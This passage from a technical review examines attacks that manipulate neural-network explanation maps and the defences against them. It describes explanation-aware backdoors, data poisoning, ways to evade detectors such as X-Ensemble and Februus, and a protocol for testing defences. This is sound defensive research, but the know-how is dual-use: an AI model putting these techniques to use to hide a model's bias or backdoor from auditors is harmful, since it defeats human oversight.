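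Tamam and colleagues tested five methods: gradient saliency, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. They attacked two networks trained on ImageNet and two trained on the small images of CIFAR-100. For each combination of network and method, they drew 100 random pairs of images and used the explanation map of one image as the target for the other. Each attack had 50,000 queries.

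The changed pictures kept their predicted class, and in the printed examples their maps closely resemble the targets. The table gives the average squared error between the maps and their targets partway through the search and at the end.

| Network and pictures | Error after 10,000 queries | Error after 50,000 queries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 25% |
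| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 29% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 34% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 25% |

The last 40,000 queries removed only a quarter to a third of the remaining error. In many runs, the distance from the target levelled off after about 25,000 queries. The pictures kept changing, and for VGG-16 on ImageNet, the loss that measures this change rose from 0.010 to 0.033. Tamam and colleagues list closeness to the original picture as a goal, but the loss their attack minimizes has no term for it, and they set no hard limit on the change. An attacker with a strict perturbation budget might have to stop much earlier.

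Errors this small don't prove that the maps look alike. The table also omits the error before the attack, so readers can't tell how much the search reduced it. Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make the attack more convincing, and they call for a better measure of success.

The same caution applies to their ranking of the methods. They call gradient saliency the least robust and Guided Backpropagation the most robust, based on the error left after the attack. But methods that concentrate their scores on fewer pixels tend to produce larger squared errors, even when the maps look equally similar. In Rieger and Hansen's white-box attacks on VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation had by far the largest change in squared error, yet its gain in correlation was only slightly higher than gradient saliency's. In AttaXAI's results on Inception-v3, Guided Backpropagation was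 one of the two methods with the lowest remaining error.

### One image for several methods, or one image for each

AttaXAI, the attack in Tamam and colleagues' paper, works on several explanation methods but fools them one at a time. Its loss contains one explanation method and one target map, and the examples show a separate changed image for each of the five methods. An image built to fool LRP did not also have to fool DeepLIFT. The abstract could suggest a joint attack, because it describes changing an image so that "several XAI methods output a specific explanation map".

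Tamam and colleagues did not test a joint attack, but extending their attack to several explanation methods would be simple in principle. The search needs only a number that ranks the candidate images, so the attacker could add up the losses for all the methods or use the largest one. If the defender returns every map with each prediction, one query per candidate would still be enough, though the attack would probably need more candidates to satisfy more targets.

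Adding a sampling-based method such as LIME would greatly increase the computation per query, and the random variation in its maps would make the candidates harder to rank.

*An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, Schrouff and Goetz, 2025) addresses another weakness of changing each pixel separately. Earlier black-box attacks that do this need many queries and struggle with methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME. One likely reason is that tiny random changes to neighbouring pixels partly cancel out over a large region, so the search has little information about which way to move a coarse map.

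Their attack places semi-transparent coloured circles on the picture and improves them with an evolution strategy. This reduces the number of values to search over. If each circle needs two numbers for position, three for colour and one each for size and transparency, 100 circles need 700 numbers, compared with 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture. A circle also changes a whole region in the same direction, which should make it better at shifting coarse explanation maps.

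Williams and colleagues report that the attack outperforms existing ones on medical and natural images, and they describe it as adaptable to methods with coarse or fine maps. An attack can be adaptable in this sense if it fools Grad-CAM with one set of circles and LIME with another, and they do not claim in their abstract that a single altered image fools both. The result is still relevant to joint attacks because the search can target Grad-CAM or LIME and could, in principle, include other methods too. But large circles might be poorly suited to drawing fine detail in a gradient saliency map, so the best kind of change for one method may work badly on another.

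*Stealthy Query-Efficient OpaqueAttack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that refines its images using feedback scores from the target system. The attack was tested on four networks and two explanation methods. Its success rate reached more than 95 per cent, and its average transfer rate was 69 per cent. The abstract is similarly unclear about whether the transfer was between networks or between explanation methods. If it was between methods, one image would often have fooled both, but the search may still have targeted only one.

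Pesce and colleagues likewise scored each image from their one-step attack on only one method.

None of the researchers report trying to make one image that causes several methods to each show a different chosen picture, so these experiments don't establish whether this is possible.

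## What a defence must assume about the attacker, and how to test it

Running several explanation methods may protect against one attacker but not another, depending on what each can change. Rieger and Hansen averaged three explanation maps, and under attack the average kept more of the original explanation than any single map did. However, their attacker could change only the image. An attacker who had trained the network could have manipulated all three maps in advance.

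### What the attacker knows, controls and has to fool

Noppel and Wressnegger describe an attacker by what the attacker knows, wants to achieve and can change in the system. The attacker may know the network's architecture and weights, the explanation method and its settings. If the defender runs several explanation methods, the attacker also needs to know what the defender does with the resulting maps.

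| Defence | What the attacker needs to know about it | What one changed input must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Maps shown side by side | Every method and its settings | Every map passes for its target |
| Mean map | The methods and their weights | The mean passes for the target |
| One method picked at random | The list of methods and their probabilities | As many maps as possible pass |
| Disagreement alarm | The distance measure and the threshold | The maps differ by less than the threshold |
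| Detector trained on maps | The detector | The detector reports a clean input |

A defender should assume that the attacker knows everything in the middle column. Cryptographers likewise assume that the attacker knows how an encryption system works, because designs leak, and they keep only the key secret. The closest equivalent to a key here is the random choice of explanation method, provided the defender makes that choice after the input arrives.

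The attacker may control the input, the model or the whole system. An attacker who controls the whole system can defeat any number of explanation methods. Noppel and Wressnegger give the example of an operator who hides a biased model by training unbiased stand-ins and showing explanations of the stand-in whose prediction is closest to the biased model's.

A defence against one goal can help an attacker with another. If a defender keeps the explanation maps nearly constant under small changes to the input, an attacker can't use such changes to make the maps show something else. But an attacker who wants a wrong prediction with an innocent-looking map then only has to change the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger point out this conflict and add that requiring the map to change whenever the class changes would help an attacker who wants to change both. A test should therefore cover attacks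 that keep the prediction and attacks that change it.

Often the attacker must finally fool a person looking at the map. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, used human judgement to define success. Seven people labelled maps as close to the target or too distant from it, and the researchers set the threshold at the mean squared error that best separated the two groups. It was 0.084 for a square target, 0.141 for the right half of the image and 0.132 for the left half. The raters agreed well about the square but much less about the left half. A tolerance that suits one target map may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same method and measure.

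### An attacker who can change the model

An attacker who changes the input has a perturbation budget, while one who changes the model has to preserve its behaviour to avoid being noticed during testing. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two versions of this second constraint: the altered model must be about as accurate as the original, or it must give the same predictions on almost every input, including the same mistakes. Neither version limits how much the weights can change.

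The function $f = x_1x_2$ shows how much this helps. No change to its input can make gradient times input give (3, 1), but an attacker who can edit the function can replace it with

$$\tilde f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 .$$

At (1, 2) the output is still 2, but the gradient is now (3, 0.5), so gradient times input gives (3, 1). Integrated gradients from zero gives (2, 0). The attacker can now reach the target, and the two methods' attributions differ even after normalisation. The edit has side effects, such as raising the output at (2, 1) from 2 to 3.5. A network with millions of weights gives the attacker many more ways to avoid side effects on the inputs that a tester is likely to try.

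Whatever the weights are, the formulas tie gradient times input to gradient saliency in any network and to $\epsilon$-LRP in a ReLU network. An attacker who keeps the architecture therefore cannot make these methods show unrelated pictures.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) were among the first to attack explanations by altering a model's weights. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, the altered model can swap the explanations of two classes or show the same chosen map for every input. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained models to conceal their unfairness from several explanation methods.

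A backdoor is more selective. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained networks that behave normally until a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger then changes the explanation, the prediction or both. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, reports a version aimed at several methods. It minimises

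$$\sum_{h} w_h\, d\big(h(x;\theta),\, r^{(h)}\big), \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1,$$

where $r^{(h)}$ is the target map for method $h$. This has the form of the joint explanation loss, but the attacker adjusts the weights $\theta$ during training and leaves the image alone except for the trigger.

The test used gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, a Grad-CAM variant that weights channels by relevance. A backdoor trained against one method had a mean squared error of 0.04 to 0.12 on that method and 0.35 to 2.3 on the other two. A single backdoor trained against all three had errors between 0.03 and 0.05. When the attack also changed the prediction, the network classified 93 per cent of clean images correctly and assigned every triggered image to the attacker's class. Preserving each method's ordinary map was harder. One method's error reached 0.76 on triggered images, though it was already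 0.48 on clean ones.

These results show that an attacker who controls training can make one model fool three methods at once. They provide little evidence about an attacker who can only make a small change to the image, because that attacker has far fewer values to adjust and cannot prepare the network in advance.

An attacker can sometimes manipulate explanations by controlling only the training data. LIME explains the model's probabilities, while accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so an attacker can change the probabilities without changing any decision. Noppel describes attacks on LIME and SHAP that exploit this, including one that only poisons the training data.

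*Composite Explanation-Aware Attacks* (2025), by Noppel and Wressnegger, describes an attack with two stages. The attacker first poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the model's prediction. When the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an image, along with a small change computed for that image to hide the trigger's effect on the explanation map. The attacker does not need to control the training procedure or build the explanation into the backdoor. This division could help in a joint attack on several explanation methods, because the trigger changes the prediction and the small change only has to satisfy the explanation losses. A defender who assumes that the attacker controls only the input would miss this combination.

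### What a failed attack proves

Research on classifiers has produced a strict rule for judging defences, most closely associated with Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack targeted the whole defence and the search was good enough to find a successful input if one existed. Otherwise, the attack may have failed because it was poorly targeted or its search was too weak.

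Noppel's backdoors illustrate the first condition. Applying SmoothGrad to a backdoor built for plain gradient saliency raised the error of the manipulated map by 0.112, which looked like modest protection. That protection disappeared when the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training loss, and the error fell to 0.011.

Hahnemann and colleagues attacked an undefended network on CIFAR-10, trying to change the prediction and make the Grad-CAM map show a square. They first used the obvious prediction loss, which pushes the image away from its true class by raising $-\log f_y(x')$. This quantity has no upper limit, so it keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, and it outweighs the explanation loss. The attack produced a convincing square for only 23 per cent of images, even after 1,000 trials with different settings. They then targeted the wrong class that the model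 already ranked highest. The prediction loss for this target shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds, and the success rate rose to 99 per cent.

Both cases used the same network and budget. An evaluator who stopped at the first loss would have concluded that an undefended network resists three-quarters of attacks.

The prediction was wrong for nearly every image after a few attack steps, but the explanation map needed at least 200 steps to settle. Hahnemann and colleagues used 500 steps in their final tests and retuned the step size and loss weight for every defended model. The best settings on the undefended networks gave the explanation loss 97 to 99 per cent of the weight.

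### The random forest in X-Ensemble

Wang and colleagues, who built the detector X-Ensemble, argue that its random forest helps protect it from attack because the forest's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They knew of no algorithm that could attack a random forest directly, so they tested X-Ensemble with images built to attack one of its component networks at a time.

The table shows how often these images avoided detection, averaged over three attack algorithms. The first number in each cell is for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the second is for CIFAR-10.

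| Component under attack | Evaded that component | Evaded the LRP component | Evaded the whole detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 98% / 98% | 65% / 57% | 39% / 34% |
| Gradient saliency | 64% / 69% | 57% / 49% | 33% / 27% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 63% / 63% | 71% / 57% | 45% / 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 98% / 98% | 93% / 63% | 37% / 28% |

The whole detector was harder to evade than the component under attack, so having five components helps when the attacker targets only one. The test did not establish that the missing gradient offers any protection, because no image had to evade all five components at once.

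The forest receives only the outputs of those five networks. If an attacker makes all five outputs match those of a clean image the forest accepts, it must accept the attacked image too. The attacker can do this using gradients from the five networks alone. An attacker could also search without gradients or train a smooth substitute for the forest. The LRP component missed 93 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images built against integrated gradients, even though Wang and colleagues did not attack it directly.

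They also report that only about 10 per cent of the images that escaped detection fooled the classifier, and conclude that doing both is very hard. But one would expect roughly that rate from images not designed to fool the classifier, since the unprotected classifier misclassifies 8 per cent of clean Fashion-MNIST images and 14 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images. A better test would start with their function that joins the classifier to the detectors, add the LRP detector, and finish with a check against the forest.

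X-Ensemble also uses the maps to repair images. When it detects an attack, it adds random noise to about half of the highest-scoring pixels and classifies the image again. An attacker who can manipulate the map can also influence which pixels the repair changes. Noppel found this weakness in Februus, a defence that uses Grad-CAM to locate a trigger and paint over it. Februus cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100 to 6 per cent, but a backdoor trained to keep the map looking normal still succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time.

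### Picking a method at random

A defender who randomly picks one of $K$ explanation methods for each input makes the attacker's result uncertain. If method $k$ is picked with probability $p_k$ and its map has error $e_k$, the expected error of the displayed map is $\sum_k p_k e_k$. This is the joint explanation loss with the probabilities as weights, so the attacker can prepare for the random pick with an ordinary joint attack. If the changed image fools every method, the attack succeeds whichever one the defender picks.

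If a defence picks one of three explanation methods at random, with equal probability, an attacker who can fool two of them succeeds two times in three. The chance of succeeding on ten different inputs in a row is $(2/3)^{10}$, or under 2 per cent. Random selection therefore helps against an attacker who must succeed on many inputs without a failure. This calculation assumes that the defence makes a separate random choice for each input and that the attacker has the same two-in-three chance on all of them.

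Failing to fool one explanation method does not necessarily expose the attacker. When the attacker keeps the prediction and changes only the explanation, a method that isn't fooled may still produce a map close to the original, which gives the user no reason to suspect an attack. A failure is more likely to raise suspicion when the prediction is wrong and the map looks strange.

Noppel argues that an attacker can never know which method an analyst will use and probably cannot prepare for every possibility. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 explanation methods, but a working system will offer far fewer, since each has to suit the network and run fast enough. Related methods also add less uncertainty than their number suggests, because an attack on one can transfer to another, as happened between gradient-based methods in the chest X-ray experiments.

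The defence must also make it hard for an attacker to get a new pick of explanation method by resubmitting the same image. An attacker who fools one method in three and can resubmit freely has an 87 per cent chance of getting a favourable map within five attempts. Deriving the pick from the image and a secret key would give identical images the same method. The attacker could get around this by altering one pixel slightly, so the defender would also have to limit near-identical submissions.

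### Alarms based on disagreement

A defender can run all the explanation methods and raise an alarm if their maps differ too much. This addresses the weakness of picking one method at random, because a single method that isn't fooled may be enough to reveal the attack. Noppel's transfer results give this some support, because a backdoor built for one method usually left the other methods' maps far from the target map.

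No published study appears to report how often an alarm based on disagreement between explanation methods goes off on clean inputs. A detection rate means little without this false-alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off on every input catches every attack.

Related evidence suggests false alarms could be common. In Warnecke and colleagues' tests on malware detectors, repeated runs of LIME agreed so little that an alarm comparing LIME's top features with another method's could go off because of LIME's random sampling alone. X-Ensemble, which does not compare maps directly, lowered accuracy on clean images from 92 to 90 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, from 86 to 82 on CIFAR-10 and from 95 to 89 on ImageNet. Unnecessary repairs after false alarms probably account for part of that loss. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures, because a clean image can trigger an alarm and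 still get the right label after repair.

Its detector was also worse at telling attacked images from clean ones when the attacker had built the attacked images on a different network. For five of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell to between 0.79 and 0.82. At that level, the detector ranks a clean image as more suspicious than an attacked one in about a fifth of pairs, so a threshold that caught most attacks would also flag many clean images.

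Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the alarm catches 90 per cent of attacks but also goes off for 5 per cent of clean inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it would catch 90 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms would be real, and staff might soon stop taking them seriously.

The defender can set the threshold $t$ using held-out clean images, for example so that 1 per cent of them have a disagreement above $t$. The attack must then target that threshold. If $D(x')$ is the disagreement between the maps, the attacker can add the term $\max(0, D(x') - t)$ to its loss. This term becomes zero once the image passes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets the attacker's maps disagree more, so an evaluation should report detection at several false-alarm rates and repeat the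 attack for each.

### Training the network to resist

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is learning and teaches it to give the right answer on the attacked images. Hahnemann and colleagues tested whether this also protects explanations. They compared three established versions, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, in which the attack during training targets only the prediction. They then built explanation-aware versions, marked with an X, which also penalise changes to the map. For X-PGD-AT, the added term is

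$$\lambda\, d\big(h_{\theta}(\tilde x),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big),$$

the distance between the new network's map of the attacked image $\tilde x$ and the original network's map of the clean image $x$.

The tests used CIFAR-10, the small network ResNet20, Grad-CAM and a budget of 8/255. In the results below, the attacker wanted the map to show a square while either keeping or changing the prediction. The explanation-aware versions were trained separately for each attack, so they have two figures for clean accuracy.

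| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Square shown, prediction kept | Square shown, attack on both | Accuracy under attack on both | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0% | – |
| PGD-AT | 76% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 35% | 91 |
| TRADES | 80% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 32% | 96 |
| MART | 75% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 38% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71%, 78% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 26% | 607 |
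| X-TRADES | 88%, 81% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29% | 589 |
| X-MART | 84%, 80% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 30% | 606 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the square, although it does not train the network to protect the map. With ATEX and CRC, two existing defences designed for explanations, the square still appeared for 22 to 38 per cent of images. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that the explanation-aware versions currently bring little or no benefit and take about six times as long to train. They do not know why ordinary adversarial training works so well. It may make the whole network respond more gradually to small changes, which would also make the map more stable.

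X-TRADES is a partial exception. When trained for the attack that leaves the prediction unchanged, it blocked the square and still classified 88 per cent of clean images correctly, well above the ordinary versions. But its accuracy was only 3 per cent against an attack on both the prediction and the map, so it suits a defender who is sure that the attacker will not try to change the prediction.

The defence was much weaker at protecting predictions. Hahnemann and colleagues also tested an attacker who wanted a wrong prediction and an unchanged map. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy fell to between 31 and 38 per cent, while the maps changed by an average squared error of only about 0.017. For most images, the user would therefore see a wrong answer and a map close to the normal one. Noppel and Wressnegger describe this conflict, in which a steady map also helps an attacker hide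 a false prediction.

Stability alone can also be misleading, because a network that gave the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore compared each defended network's maps of clean images with those of the original network. Ordinary training changed the maps by a mean squared error of 0.036 to 0.047, so some of the robustness came with different explanations of clean images.

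They expect the findings to carry over to larger datasets and networks but have not tested this. For joint attacks, the restriction to Grad-CAM is the more important limitation. ResNet20's last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid, so the Grad-CAM map has only 64 independent values before enlargement, and the results may not hold for a detailed gradient map. The experiments also never required an image to fool two explanation methods at once. The full set of experiments took about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors, even though Grad-CAM is one of the fastest methods. Explanation-aware training against several methods would have to compute and differentiate every map at each attack step.

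### A test protocol

None of the defences covered here has been tested against a joint attack that gives each explanation method its own target and meets the standard for classifiers. The following procedure would produce such an attack.

1. **Define success before the attack.** State which maps the attacker must control and how close each must come to its target. People should set the tolerance for each method and type of target.
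2. **Use equal budgets.** Every attack should start from the same images and have the same limit on the change. Otherwise a defence can look strong because its attacker changed the image less.
3. **Run the controls.** Attack each method alone, attack the prediction alone, and add random noise of the same size. The attacks on single methods show whether each target is reachable by itself. The other two show how much the maps move when nobody is steering them.
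4. **Tune the attack on the defended system.** Try several step sizes and several weightings of the losses, including one that favours the map furthest from its tolerance.
5. **Add steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising.** Plot each method's loss separately to catch optimisation failures.
6. **Try targets that are known to be reachable.** Take the image from a successful attack on one method and record what all the methods show for it. Then start again from the original image with those maps as the targets. The recorded image is itself a solution, and at least one of its maps shows a chosen picture.
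7. **Try other routes.** Apply images built on an undefended network and run a search without gradients. If either succeeds more often than the white-box attack, the white-box search was too weak.
8. **Report results for each method and each image.** Give the distance to the target before and after the attack, the share of images on which every condition held at once, the accuracy on clean images and any false alarms.

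Separate success rates cannot replace the joint rate. If an attack fools each of three methods on 90 per cent of images, it may fool all three at once on anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. Sample size also matters, because an attack that fails on all 100 test images could still have a true success rate of about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The controls make a failed joint attack easier to interpret:

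| Each method attacked alone | Reachable joint targets | Chosen joint targets | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some fail | Not yet informative | Fail | A method may be robust, its target infeasible or its gradient unusable |
| Succeed | Fail | Fail | The joint search is too weak to judge the defence |
| Succeed | Succeed | Fail | The chosen targets may conflict, or may be harder to find than the reachable ones |
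| Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | The defence fails against this attacker |

In the third case, the evaluator can relax the targets. If the attack then succeeds, the defence has blocked only the original targets, and an attacker may be able to deceive the user with others.
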